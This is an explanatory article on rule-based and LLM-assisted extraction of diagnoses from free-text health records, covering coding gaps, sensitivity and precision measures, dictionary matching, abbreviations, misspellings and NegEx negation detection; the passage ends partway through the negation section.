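# Automated extraction of diagnoses from free-text health records: why rule-based systems miss cases and how to show that the data is reliable

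## Why diagnoses are extracted from free text, and how errors are counted

Automated extraction of diagnoses uses software to find the conditions that clinicians have written about in health records and turn them into structured data, which a computer can search and count. Researchers use the results to identify patients with a disease, public health bodies to track its spread, and hospitals to fill gaps in the record that a doctor sees. The older programs are rule-based systems, which use hand-written word lists, text patterns and logical rules. Newer ones learn from examples, and the newest use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can take instructions in ordinary words. All of them miss some cases and wrongly identify others.

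### Codes and free text

An electronic health record holds diagnoses as codes and as free text. A code is an entry that a clinician or clerk picks from a clinical terminology, a standard list of medical concepts such as SNOMED CT, Read or ICD-10. Free text is what staff write in ordinary language, such as progress notes, letters and discharge summaries. Many systems also have a problem list, a structured summary of the patient's conditions that clinicians are supposed to keep up to date.

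How often diagnoses are coded depends heavily on the setting. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Britain, coding is common in GP surgeries but rare in hospital outpatient clinics, where free text is often the only source. As a result, nobody has a national picture of which diagnoses outpatients have. *Local adaptation and validation of a transdiagnostic risk calculator* (2025) reports that only 39,771 of 430,746 patients in one mental health database, about 9%, had a structured ICD-10 code for a mental disorder, because staff generally filled in that field only when they admitted someone to a ward.

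Clinicians write free text instead of coding partly because they lack time. Davies, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Primary healthcare professionals' approach to clinical coding*, interviewed 19 staff of Welsh general practices. One GP said that a ten-minute appointment left no time to search for the right code. Another searched for up to three clicks, then used the nearest code available. An administrator described records in which the code was "had a chat to patient" and the text beneath it gave a diagnosis of stage four prostate cancer. A search for prostate cancer codes would miss such a patient. The interviewees were volunteers who probably cared more about coding than most of their colleagues, so ordinary practice may well be worse.

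Clinicians would have other reasons to use free text even if appointments were longer. Sometimes no code fits, and *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records* (Ford, Carroll and colleagues, 2016) reports that clinicians prefer to describe vague diagnoses, strange collections of symptoms and psychosocial problems in words. Text also lets them express doubt, whereas a code can label a patient too early. One of the Welsh GPs thought it "quite bold" to code a definitive diagnosis without being sure, and coded symptoms instead. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (2020) adds stigma, poor training and the loss of information between hospital and GP, with some new diagnoses reaching the GP record only in a letter. Falls, frailty and delirium in older people cut across the usual disease categories, which is why Guellil, Andres and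 colleagues (2026) used free text in *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*.

Gaps in problem lists also lead to more gaps. Researchers who had observed and interviewed 63 clinicians report in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* (2023) that many had stopped updating the lists because they found them incomplete, which made the lists worse and discouraged other clinicians too.

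### What codes alone miss

A review by Ford and colleagues, now ten years old, gathered 67 studies that used text to detect patients with a named condition. The studies were published between 2000 and 2015 and were mostly American. Only 19 compared codes and text directly, and in those the median share of true cases found was 62% with codes alone and 78% with both. Text alone did not differ significantly from codes alone, so the gain came from combining them.

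The results behind these medians vary widely. In one study of inflammatory bowel disease, codes found 27% of cases, while codes and text together found all of them. Adding text didn't help in a study of atrial fibrillation, where codes alone found 61.7% of cases and the combination found 60%. Many of the 19 studies also left out some of the measures, so the two medians are not based on exactly the same studies. Ford and colleagues wanted the finding confirmed in a larger pool.

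Reading the notes by hand gives a more direct measure of what structured fields lack. Poulos, Zhu and Shah (2021) did this for 516 patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 at a large London teaching hospital. The problem lists held 2,841 diagnoses and the free text yielded another 1,722, so the lists contained 62% of the total. Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues (2025), in *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system*, cite this audit to explain why they built MiADE, a program that suggests structured entries to clinicians from the notes they write. The period was unusual, since it covered the first peak of the pandemic and came a year after the hospital had switched to a new record system. But problem lists were incomplete elsewhere too, and some conditions were missed more often than others. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing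 multimorbidity* (2022) found that list entries for emergency patients with heart failure were usually correct, but that the lists captured 28.6% of obesity cases and 51% of depression cases, compared with 80.8% for the best-recorded of the ten most common conditions.

For self-harm the gap may be much larger. In *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* (2026), a team led from the University of New Mexico studied the records of 1.33 million US veterans, only 1.85% of whom had a code for self-harm. The team trained a model on structured data to estimate the probability of uncoded self-harm for every other veteran. They then picked 97 of these veterans, one for each percentage point from 1 to 97, searched their notes by hand, and found self-harm documented in 39 of the 97 charts. They shifted the model's probabilities until they summed to 39 across those charts,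 and applied the same shift to everyone without a code. They estimated that codes capture 23.4% of all documented self-harm (95% confidence interval 17.8% to 31.5%).

That estimate relies on a small sample of 97 charts. The charts were spread evenly over the probability scale, while most uncoded veterans are near the bottom of it, and the estimate assumes that a single correction holds across the whole scale. Veterans without a code may still have been monitored, because the veterans' health service also tracks suicidal behaviour through standard note templates. Still, even at the upper end of the interval, the codes miss more than two thirds of documented histories. Among veterans who did have a code, only 22.6% ever had self-harm on their problem list.

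The common claim that 80% of health record data is unstructured comes from business data, according to Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*. They measured the overlap between notes and codes by running extraction software over the notes of 1.8 million Dutch GP patients and looking for a code of similar meaning in the same patient's record. Only 36% of the conditions found in the text had a matching code, while 75% of coded conditions also appeared in the text. The unmatched 64% is not a count of missing diagnoses, because the "conditions" include symptoms and were picked out by software rather than people. The results do suggest that the codes leave out a much larger share of what is in the notes than the notes leave out of what is coded.

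Free text also misses cases. In *Leveraging free-text diagnoses to identify patients with diabetes mellitus, obesity or dyslipidaemia*, Balaj, Burgstaller and colleagues compared the diagnoses that doctors had typed into a dedicated field with prescriptions, laboratory values and body mass index for 6,000 patients from ten Swiss general practices. The typed diagnoses missed 11.0% of diabetes cases and 50.7% of obesity cases, but they were the only evidence for 14.0% of diabetes cases and 19.5% of obesity cases. Doctors had written down obesity for about a quarter of patients with a body mass index between 30 and 35, and for more than four fifths of those above 40. The researchers did not read the longer consultation notes, which may have contained more diagnoses.

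How much free text adds also depends on how good the codes already are. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* (2026) concerns eosinophilic oesophagitis, a chronic inflammation of the gullet. In its development set, codes found 75% of cases, and codes plus an LLM's reading of the text found 91%. In the validation set, codes alone found 86%, and neither of two methods that used the LLM on text alone found a higher share.

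Codes can be wrong as well as missing. In a manual review of 400 patients, *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* (2025) found 39 with a code for a suicide attempt or self-harm that their notes did not support. *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* (2026) found that neither codes nor narrative in dental records were consistently more complete, and that each matched the experts' diagnosis only about half the time. Reading text is therefore most justified when a condition has no good code, carries stigma or leaves no trace in prescriptions and test results.

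### From words to a decision about the patient

A program that extracts diagnoses works in three steps, and it can miss a diagnosis at any of them. First, it finds each mention, meaning a word or phrase in a note that names or describes a condition, and links it to a concept in a terminology, so that "MI" and "heart attack" lead to the same entry. Second, it checks the context, because "No sign of pneumonia", "?pneumonia" and "mother had pneumonia" all contain the word but do not establish that the patient has the disease. Third, it combines the mentions from all of a patient's notes, often with codes, prescriptions and test results, and classifies the patient as a case or a non-case.

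### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Counting errors requires a reference standard, which is a set of labels made by people, usually trained readers, after reading the same records. Comparing the system's output with these labels puts each patient in one of four groups. A true positive is a patient who has the condition according to both the system and the reference standard. A false positive has it only according to the system, a false negative only according to the reference standard, and a true negative according to neither.

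The table applies the usual measures to two invented systems, each run on the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the condition.

| | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | | 70 | 90 |
| False negatives (FN) | | 30 | 10 |
| False positives (FP) | | 5 | 35 |
| True negatives (TN) | | 895 | 865 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.4% | 96.1% |
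| Positive predictive value (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) | 93.3% | 72.0% |
| F-score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system finds, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves out. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are cases. It falls as a condition becomes rarer, even if the system stays the same. Ford and colleagues describe two cultures of reporting. Medical researchers tend to give sensitivity and specificity, while computer scientists give precision (positive predictive value), recall (sensitivity) and the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

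System A misses 30 patients and system B misses 10, yet their F-scores are identical because false negatives and false positives lower the score equally, and A raises few false alarms. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how the data will be used. If a nurse checks every flagged patient, B's 35 false alarms take about an afternoon to review, but nobody will look at the 30 patients A missed. The F2-score gives recall more weight than precision, and is 0.74 for A and 0.86 for B. Reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value side by side still tells a reader more.

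An F-score pooled over several conditions can also hide missed cases, because common conditions dominate it. The best models that Guellil and colleagues tested reached a pooled score of 0.883 for finding mentions of twelve geriatric syndromes. Frailty, falls and delirium scored above 0.94, while the rarer syndromes scored lower.

High specificity is also weak evidence that a program misses few cases. A program that flagged nobody would have a specificity of 100%, and in the table's population it would classify 90% of patients correctly.

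All of these measures are relative to the reference standard. If the people who created it read only the notes, a condition that no one wrote down cannot count as a false negative, even if the patient had it.

### Mentions, notes and patients

The same formulas apply whether the unit is a mention, a note or a patient, but the results measure different things. Suppose a patient's notes mention diabetes ten times and the program recognises only one of those mentions. Sensitivity is 10% per mention, but 100% per patient if one mention is enough to put the patient on the list.

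Because of this repetition, a search that misses some mentions of a condition can still find the patient. *SemEHR* (2018) describes a search system that found 46 million mentions of medical concepts in 18 million psychiatric documents. In a random sample of 1,000 patients, 23 had HIV according to blood tests. Searching for the concept "HIV diagnosis" found 8 of them, searching for "HIV positive" found 20, and the two searches together found 21. Repetition doesn't help when a patient's condition is mentioned only once, and it helps less when a doctor uses the same unusual abbreviation every time.

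More notes also give a program more chances to flag a patient wrongly. A program that wrongly flags one note in 200 has a specificity of 99.5% per note. If its errors are independent and one flagged note is enough to put a patient on the list, a patient without the condition who has 100 notes has a 39% chance of being listed. Specificity per patient can therefore be very poor even when specificity per note is high.

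Scores per document are often slightly higher than scores per mention. On the geriatric summaries, the best F-score rose from 0.883 per mention to 0.897 per document, because a program can mark the wrong stretch of words and still give the document the right label. *Extraction of Information Related to Drug Safety Surveillance* (2020) reports a similar rise of one to two percentage points for links between drugs and their side effects or the reasons for prescribing them. According to the same study, patient care needs a summary for each patient, which neither score measures.

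The unit also matters for the figures on codes. Ford and colleagues and the London audit both report 62%, but the match is a coincidence. The figure from Ford and colleagues is a median, across studies, of the share of patients with one particular condition whom codes identified. The London figure is a share of all diagnoses, so a patient with fifteen diagnoses counted for more than a patient with two.

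## Finding the words: synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings

Most rule-based systems find diagnoses by comparing the words of a note with a list of disease names. The Freetext Matching Algorithm, which Shah, Martinez and Hemingway (2012) describe in *The freetext matching algorithm*, turned text from British GP records into codes from the Read terminology, which GPs used at the time. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a good example because its developers documented each step and many of its errors. Newer rule-based systems still depend on word lists. According to the review *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (2026), developers typically start with terms from experts or standard terminologies, then refine the list with text patterns and feedback from clinicians.

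### How the Freetext Matching Algorithm worked

Suppose a GP typed "Fracure of right femur", leaving out a letter. The program would process this invented entry as follows:

1. It deletes phrases that the practice's computer has generated, converts the text to lower case and splits it into words.
2. It looks up each word in two dictionaries. One contains every word used in a Read term, and the other contains ordinary British English. "Fracure" is in neither.
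3. It treats an unknown word as a misspelling and tries to correct it by inserting or substituting a letter. Here, inserting a "t" gives "fracture". If no correction works, the program ignores the word, which may be somebody's name.
4. It labels words whose context changes their meaning, for example because the GP wrote "no" in front of them.
5. It tries to match sequences of up to five words to a coded term. Word order doesn't matter, and words like "of" and "the" don't count. "Right" and "left" don't count either if the coded term lacks them, so the GP's phrase can match "fracture femur".
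6. If nothing matches exactly, it replaces parts of the phrase with entries from a hand-made synonym table and tries again.
7. It scores every possible match, deducting points for synonyms and for some kinds of unmatched words, and picks the term with the highest score. If no term reaches a minimum score, it outputs nothing.

Shah and colleagues first had to adapt the terminology. They kept 42,931 of the 104,802 coded terms in the database, mostly diagnoses. They left out administrative entries, procedures and any term with more than five significant words, because long terms were hard to match and doctors seldom used them. They also removed wording that no doctor would type, such as "NEC" for "not elsewhere classified", and marked some words as optional. For example, a note needs only one of the words "bronchus" and "lung" to match "Benign neoplasm of bronchus or lung NOS".

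The team improved the program by trial and error. In each round they ran it on several hundred randomly chosen entries, read the output, and changed the program or its tables to prevent the errors they found.

### Two tests and a comparison

Shah and colleagues tested the program on two random samples of 1,000 texts that they had not looked at during development. One sample consisted of entries about deaths. The other, more general sample came from a study of coronary artery disease, with half the texts from patients and half from controls. On the general sample they also ran MetaMap, a widely used program from the US National Library of Medicine.

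| Program | Texts | Diagnoses found | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freetext Matching Algorithm | Deaths | 683 of 735 | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Freetext Matching Algorithm | General | 346 of 447 | 77.4% | 91.5% |
| MetaMap, same terms | General | 286 of 447 | 64.0% | 69.4% |
| MetaMap, full Read vocabulary | General | 273 of 447 | 61.1% | 93.8% |

The texts about deaths were probably easier because they contained little besides diagnoses, with one for every 10 words, compared with one for every 58 words in the general sample. The 77.4% is therefore a better guide to everyday notes, but it pools all diagnoses and so doesn't show whether the program detected some of them poorly. Shah also judged the output of his own program, and no second reader checked for errors he had missed.

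*Natural language processing in clinical neuroscience and psychiatry* explains that MetaMap splits a text into words, analyses its grammar, generates candidate concepts for each phrase and combines the candidates that fit best. Its concepts come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges many medical terminologies into one. Shah and colleagues say the two programs performed similarly, but MetaMap found 73 fewer diagnoses even with the full Read vocabulary. It did not recognise some short and very common abbreviations, including "MI" for myocardial infarction (heart attack).

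This is weak evidence that the British program had a better matching method, because its developers had built its synonym table from records in the same database, while MetaMap ran with the same terms but without those synonyms. MetaMap did far better in other conditions. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* (Reátegui and Ratté, 2018) reported an average sensitivity of 88% for MetaMap and 91% for cTAKES, a similar program from the Mayo Clinic, on notes from a public research challenge about obesity. These results were measured after grouping related concepts, so some apparent misses in such tests are cases where the program found the right words but linked them to a neighbouring concept.

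### Why sensitivity suffers first

On the general sample, the Freetext Matching Algorithm missed 101 diagnoses and produced 32 false positives. This imbalance is typical of dictionary matching. If a doctor uses a phrase that isn't in the tables, the program misses the diagnosis. It produces a false positive only when the words of a note happen to match a listed term but mean something else.

Shah and colleagues give an example of each. The program extracted nothing from "significant mitral regurg" in a heart scan report because it didn't recognise "regurg" as short for "regurgitation", the leaking of a heart valve. In another note, which described an exercise test, it coded "very significant, >3mm, st depression" as a depressive disorder. ST depression is a dip in one segment of a heart tracing and can indicate a poor blood supply to the heart.

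One new entry in the synonym table would fix the first error. The second needs a rule that recognises the phrase "st depression" and stops the program from matching "depression" within it. Someone has to think of every such phrase or find it in the output.

Cautious design widens the gap between sensitivity and precision. The program gave no code when the text was ambiguous, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this made its sensitivity lower than its precision. Raising the minimum score has the same effect, because it removes doubtful matches whether they are right or wrong.

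Programs also miss cases partly because of how developers check them. False positives appear in the output, where anyone checking it will notice them, but finding a missed diagnosis means reading notes for which the program produced nothing. In *Validation of an Improved Computer-Assisted Technique for Mining Free-Text Electronic Medical Records*, Duz, Marshall and Parkin (2017) found it much easier to remove false positives from a selected subset of veterinary records than to search a whole database for false negatives. A team that mostly reads output will therefore tend to produce a precise program that misses many diagnoses.

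### What dictionary matching misses

#### Synonyms and numbers

The most obvious cause of missed cases is a synonym that isn't in the system's word lists. *Automated Extraction of Diagnostic Criteria From Electronic Health Records* (Leroy, Gu and colleagues, 2018) presents a rule-based program for finding descriptions of behaviour that count towards a diagnosis of autism. The program used 104 patterns built on 92 word lists, with 1,787 terms in total. On 50 new records, it found 43% of the relevant sentences, with a precision of 76%.

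The program's results depended on how uniformly clinicians described a behaviour. It found 59% of sentences about nonverbal behaviour, for which clinicians tend to use stock phrases like "eye contact", but only 20% of those about a child's failure to share enjoyment or interests with others. Clinicians can describe that failure in many ways, and it had the fewest examples in the development records. Both percentages may be too high. Clinicians reviewed 366 of the program's findings that were missing from the reference standard and added 277 of them, but nobody searched for sentences that both the program and the original annotators had missed.

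Synonyms can differ only in how a number is written. Hanauer, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Complexities, variations, and errors of numbering within clinical notes*, searched about 100 million notes at the University of Michigan's hospitals and clinics. They found 3,251 patients whose notes contained "stage 3 chronic kidney disease" or "stage III chronic kidney disease". Searching only for the version with "3" would have missed 67% of these patients, and searching only for the version with "III" would have missed 19%.

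Repeated mentions did little to prevent missed patients here, because 86% of these patients had only one of the two versions anywhere in their notes. A search for other phrases, such as "CKD 3", would still find some of them. But in eight of the ten pairs that Hanauer and colleagues tested, searching for the wrong numeral missed more than half the patients, and the better numeral varied by diagnosis. Arabic numerals found more patients with type 2 diabetes, while Roman numerals found more with class III malocclusion, a misalignment of the jaws.

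#### Abbreviations

Clinicians abbreviate often. Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, had medical graduates label every abbreviation in 1,102 discharge summaries, mostly from cardiology. The graduates labelled 33,824 abbreviations, about one word in seven. Older general-purpose programs handled abbreviations poorly. Wu, Denny and colleagues (2012), in *A comparative study of current Clinical Natural Language Processing systems*, tested MetaMap, cTAKES and MedLEE on 1,112 abbreviations and found F-scores from 0.165 to 0.601.

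Adding an abbreviation to the dictionary works well if it has one meaning, but 22.6% of the abbreviations in the Malaysian summaries were ambiguous. "MR" occurred 247 times and meant "modified release" (of a drug) 132 times, "mitral regurgitation" 84 times and "mister" 31 times. A program that coded every "MR" as mitral regurgitation would be correct about a third of the time. "PR" nearly always meant "pulse rate", but in 6 of 340 cases it meant pulmonary regurgitation, a leak in a different heart valve.

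Developers often leave ambiguous abbreviations out. The Freetext Matching Algorithm, for example, could exclude acronyms with more than one possible meaning. Excluding "PR" loses only 6 true mentions and avoids 334 false ones, but excluding "MR" loses 84 true mentions. The effect on a list of patients depends on how many of them have the condition written out in full elsewhere in their records.

#### Misspellings

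Misspelling rates vary with the type of note. Workman, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *An efficient prototype method to identify and correct misspellings in clinical text*, looked for misspellings of the 1,000 most common words in two sets of notes from the US veterans' health service. They found 211 misspelled forms in 26,786 emergency department notes, but only 48 in 50,000 pathology reports. Medical words may be misspelled most often. *The Revival of the Notes Field* reports that most of the frequent errors in Italian outpatient notes were in medical jargon, and that "polimialgia" (polymyalgia, a painful inflammatory disease) was misspelled 19 times for every 100 correct uses.

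Simple spelling correction fixes only some of these errors. In the emergency notes, 49% of the misspelled forms lacked a letter and 13% had a wrong one, errors that inserting or substituting a letter can repair. Most of the others had swapped letters or an extra letter. If British GPs made similar mistakes, the correction step in the Freetext Matching Algorithm could have fixed at most 62% of them.

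A misspelling can also produce another real word. Macri, Teoh and colleagues (2023), in *A case study in applying artificial intelligence-based named entity recognition*, found both "fourht nerve palsy" and "forth nerve palsy" in the notes of an Australian eye clinic. A program that corrects only words missing from its dictionary would not correct "forth".

#### Separated words and unnamed conditions

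Sometimes the right words are present but separated by other text. The autism program allowed up to five words between the parts of a pattern, so it missed "Eye contact, while it was also present, was limited at times." *Concept selection for phenotypes and diseases using learn to rank* mentions a similar case from a set of annotated clinical texts, in which other words split the disorder "Right ventricular … dilated". Allowing a longer gap finds more of these phrases but also joins unrelated words. Even with a limit of five, one of the autism patterns matched the meaningless fragment "frequently will exhibit difficulty handling loud".

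Mentions that never name the condition are the hardest to find. Clinicians counted "being a picky eater" as evidence for one of the autism criteria, but no such phrase appeared in the records used to develop the program. In other cases they relied on information elsewhere in the record, which the program's patterns could not use.

Such descriptions are common for some conditions. In *MedError*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four published programs that extract information on delirium, falls, physical function and social circumstances. Some were rule-based and others were trained on examples, and all were run at hospitals other than those that had developed them. The researchers classified 1,187 errors, including 480 false negatives. Implied meaning was one of the three most frequent causes of error overall, and it caused most of the misses when the task was to identify patients who needed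 help with transferring, such as moving from a bed to a chair. This problem is probably less common for diseases with established names.

### The long tail of phrasing

A few wordings usually account for most mentions of a condition, and many rare ones make up the rest. Hanauer and colleagues found "type 2 diabetes" in 871,228 notes, "DM2" in 167,534, "type II diabetes" in 109,739, "T2DM" in 70,314 and "TIIDM" in 992. Four notes had "type 21 diabetes", presumably a typing error.

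The eye clinic's records contain many wordings that are rarely used. Macri and colleagues trained a model to mark diagnoses in 33,455 notes, and it marked 123,194 passages. After they removed capitals and punctuation, 5,070 different strings remained. The 20 most common made up about 37% of all passages, and each of the others occurred about 15 times on average. These strings cover every eye condition in the clinic, and some are errors, since only 82% of what the model marked in a test was correct. But a single condition could also have many names. The researchers list 25 for a palsy of the sixth cranial nerve, which moves the eye outwards, including "abducens palsy" and "vith cnp".

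This pattern limits what a word list can achieve. If a program recognises every listed phrase and nothing else, its sensitivity per mention is

sensitivity = (mentions that use a listed phrase) / (all mentions).

The invented table below applies this to 1,000 mentions of heart attacks, with the commonest phrases added to the list first.

| Phrase added to the list | Mentions | Sensitivity so far |
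|---|---|---|
| myocardial infarction | 400 | 40.0% |
| MI | 250 | 65.0% |
| heart attack | 120 | 77.0% |
| NSTEMI | 70 | 84.0% |
| STEMI | 50 | 89.0% |
| myocardial infarct | 25 | 91.5% |
| coronary thrombosis | 10 | 92.5% |
| 75 other wordings, one mention each | 75 | 100% |

The first three phrases find 77% of the mentions, and the next four add 15.5 percentage points. After that, each new phrase adds a tenth of a point, so the developer would have to add 75 more to find the rest. The table also shows that if the developer drops the common abbreviation "MI" from the first seven phrases because it can also stand for mitral insufficiency, sensitivity falls from 92.5% to 67.5%.

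Even with all 75 rare wordings added, the program would not find 100% of mentions in the next batch of notes, because doctors will use some wordings that did not appear in the first batch. The statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised an estimate of how often this happens. It divides the number of wordings seen exactly once by the total number of mentions, which here gives 75 / 1,000, or 7.5%. The program would therefore probably miss about 7.5% of mentions in new notes of the same kind. It could miss many more in notes from another hospital with its own abbreviations.

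### Remedies and their false positives

#### Larger terminologies

A bigger dictionary may not solve the problem, because most of its contents are irrelevant to any given set of notes. The UMLS now has more than four million concepts, according to *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* (2025). *Comparison of UMLS terminologies to identify risk of heart disease* reports that 129 of the 155 terminologies in the UMLS had no terms in a set of notes about patients with diabetes. The most useful terminology was the Consumer Health Vocabulary, which collects the words that lay people use.

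A larger dictionary also contains more words with several meanings. "Cold" can be a temperature, an infection or, in capitals, chronic obstructive lung disease. Very short entries cause the most problems. *Rewriting and suppressing UMLS terms for improved biomedical term identification* reports 4.0 billion matches to UMLS terms in a search of research abstracts. About 651,000 different terms occurred in the abstracts, and a rule that suppressed 1,009 very short ones removed 1.9 billion of the matches.

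Leroy and colleagues considered building their autism program on MetaMap and tried it on two records. It linked 259 phrases to 632 candidate concepts, of which 46.5% were correct and useful. Only 27% of the phrases overlapped with text about the diagnostic criteria. They decided to write their own word lists.

*A deep database of medical abbreviations and acronyms for natural language processing* (Grossman Liu, Grossman and colleagues, 2021) combines eight inventories of abbreviations into one with 104,057 abbreviations and 170,426 meanings. A program can look up the possible meanings of "MR" in such an inventory, but it still has to choose between them. One solution is to make this choice in a separate step before the dictionary search. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* (2026) describes a system that first expands abbreviations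 and then links the text to SNOMED CT.

The words around an ambiguous abbreviation often make its meaning clear. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues trained classifiers to choose between the meanings of five such abbreviations. For "MR", the best classifier used features learned from local discharge summaries and reached an F-score of 0.99, compared with 0.87 for hand-designed features. The gap may be exaggerated, because the team created artificial extra examples of rare meanings only for the learned features. For "PR", whose rarest meaning had only six examples, no method scored above 0.65. In a separate task, identifying which words were abbreviations, the best model's F-score fell from 0.95 on cardiology summaries to 0.85 on general medicine summaries.

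#### Lists built from local notes

A team can go through every word in its own records instead of importing a dictionary. Duz and colleagues did this with 17,561 entries about 335 horses. They listed all 16,882 different words and picked out 57 terms that might indicate colic, including abbreviations and misspellings. A search for these terms returned 291 entries, of which 226 were about colic according to a clinician who read everything. The team then wrote 131 word combinations that signalled a false positive, and five that restored entries wrongly removed. This left 239 entries, including all 226 true ones, and raised precision from 78% to 94.6%.

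Starting with a broad list and then pruning it avoids the bias towards precision that comes from reading only the output. Building the lists for colic and three other categories took about 30 hours, compared with 80 hours to read all the entries by hand. But Duz and colleagues tested their lists on the same entries they had built them from, so every misspelling in the test was already available to them. The perfect sensitivity for colic therefore doesn't show how well the lists would work on new notes. A list of single words also can't capture a condition that the notes describe without naming.

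#### Fuzzy matching

Fuzzy matching accepts words that are close in spelling to a listed word. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one word into another. "Sucidal" is one edit away from "suicidal".

Matching words by edit distance can confuse one medical term with another, because many are spelled similarly. "Hypertension" (high blood pressure) is two edits away from "hypotension" (low blood pressure), and "MI" is one edit away from "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis. A fixed limit on edit distance is therefore riskiest for short words and for pairs of terms that differ only by a prefix.

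Workman and colleagues reduced the problem by adding two more conditions. A candidate had to occur in similar contexts to the correct word, which they measured with Word2Vec, a method that represents each word by a list of numbers learned from the words around it. It also had to be absent from a medical dictionary, so that the program would not replace one real word with another. In about 90% of the resulting pairs, the candidate was a true misspelling of the correct word. In most of the others, it was a misspelling of a different word or a real word missing from the dictionary.

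The method has gaps for rare diagnoses. It covered only the 1,000 most frequent words in each set of notes, ignored spellings that occurred fewer than five times, and excluded words of fewer than four letters. Workman and colleagues did not measure how many misspellings it missed. The dictionary condition also prevents it from catching errors such as "forth" for "fourth".

#### Learned synonyms

Words that appear in similar contexts may also be synonyms. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a typical procedure for finding terms for social factors such as housing. The team started with terms from earlier studies and questionnaires, which an expert reviewed, and added synonyms and related terms from the UMLS. They then used a language model to find phrases with similar meanings in a large collection from medical literature, and filtered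 the results in several rounds.

The filtering is essential because words that occur in similar contexts can mean different things. Doctors write about hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid) and hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid) in almost identical sentences. Phrases from medical literature also won't include many of the abbreviations and misspellings in local notes.

#### Rules suggested by language models

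An LLM can draw on many more expressions than a small team of developers is likely to think of. It can also extract diagnoses directly from the notes, but some developers use it only to write the rules, because rules take little computing power to run and people can inspect them.

Shi and Bucher (2025), in *Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System*, tried this for infections after surgery. They first asked two LLMs, both small enough to run on a single machine in a secure computing centre, to pick out relevant passages from notes. The models found 98% and 99% of the passages that annotators had marked, but only 10% and 8% of the passages they picked had been marked. The models did better than these low percentages suggest, since many of the extra passages contained useful clues that the annotators had not marked. In a sample of 100 apparent errors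 from each model, 15 and 24 passages were irrelevant.

Shi and Bucher then asked the models for keywords, which together covered 100% of the test passages. But the team's existing rules had already matched those passages, so the test shows that the models could recover known vocabulary but not whether they could find wordings that the rules missed. The researchers did not measure the keywords' precision, and some keywords were far too general. From a sentence about fluid in the abdomen, the models suggested "thickening" and "enhancement", which occur in all sorts of scan reports. When told to avoid overgeneralising, the models produced better phrases, such as "diffuse thickening".

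Measured gains in sensitivity have so far been small. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, to write text patterns for a rule-based program, add spelling variants and synonyms, and then revise the patterns based on the program's errors. Revisions aimed at false negatives raised sensitivity slightly, and those aimed at false positives raised precision slightly.

A study outside medicine suggests how to get more from this approach. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had an LLM write text patterns to find personal information in court decisions. Patterns written in response to a single request reached an F-score of 0.74 for items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, but only 0.07 for items defined by meaning, such as people, organisations and places. When the model revised the patterns based on their errors, the score for meaning-based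 items rose to 0.38, but the score for formatted items fell to 0.63. The researchers then tested each revision on text the model had not been given, and kept it only if it did not lower the F-score on that text or if it improved precision. The scores rose to 0.84 for formatted items and 0.44 for meaning-based items.

Most disease names resemble the meaning-based items, although expressions such as "T2DM" and "stage III" have a fairly regular format. Even the refined rules did worse on the meaning-based items than the same LLM did reading the text directly. If a team keeps its rules, testing them on unseen text is useful whoever writes them, because a phrase added to catch one missed case may create several false positives elsewhere.

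## Deciding whether the patient has the condition: negation, doubt, history and family

Once a program has found a disease name in a note, it has to check the context, because doctors often name diseases that the patient doesn't have. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, had a physician mark every mention of 55 conditions relevant to lung disease in 90 emergency department reports. Almost half of the 1,620 mentions (773) were statements that the condition was absent, so a program that counted every mention as a diagnosis would have been wrong about all of those.

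This step is known as context detection. If a program applies a "no" to the wrong condition, it discards a true diagnosis and may miss the patient, and if it overlooks a "no", it records a false case.

### NegEx

*A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, the best-known method for detecting negation. After another program has marked the conditions in a sentence, NegEx looks for trigger phrases such as "no", "denies" and "no evidence of", and negates any marked condition that follows with at most five words in between. A few triggers, such as "unlikely", negate a condition that comes before them. NegEx ignores phrases that contain a negative word but deny nothing, such as "gram negative" (a type of bacteria) and "not rule out". The stretch of text that a trigger affects is called its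 scope. Later versions added terminating words such as "but", which end the scope early.

Chapman and colleagues compared the original version with an older program on 1,000 sentences from intensive care discharge summaries. The older program had fewer trigger phrases and negated everything from the trigger phrase to the end of the sentence. Physicians had rated each of the 1,235 conditions in the sentences as present, absent or ambiguous. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

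| | Older program | NegEx |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of a trigger | To the end of the sentence | Five words |
| Absent conditions correctly negated | 286 of 343 | 267 of 343 |
| Absent conditions missed | 57 | 76 |
| Other conditions wrongly negated | 132 | 49 |

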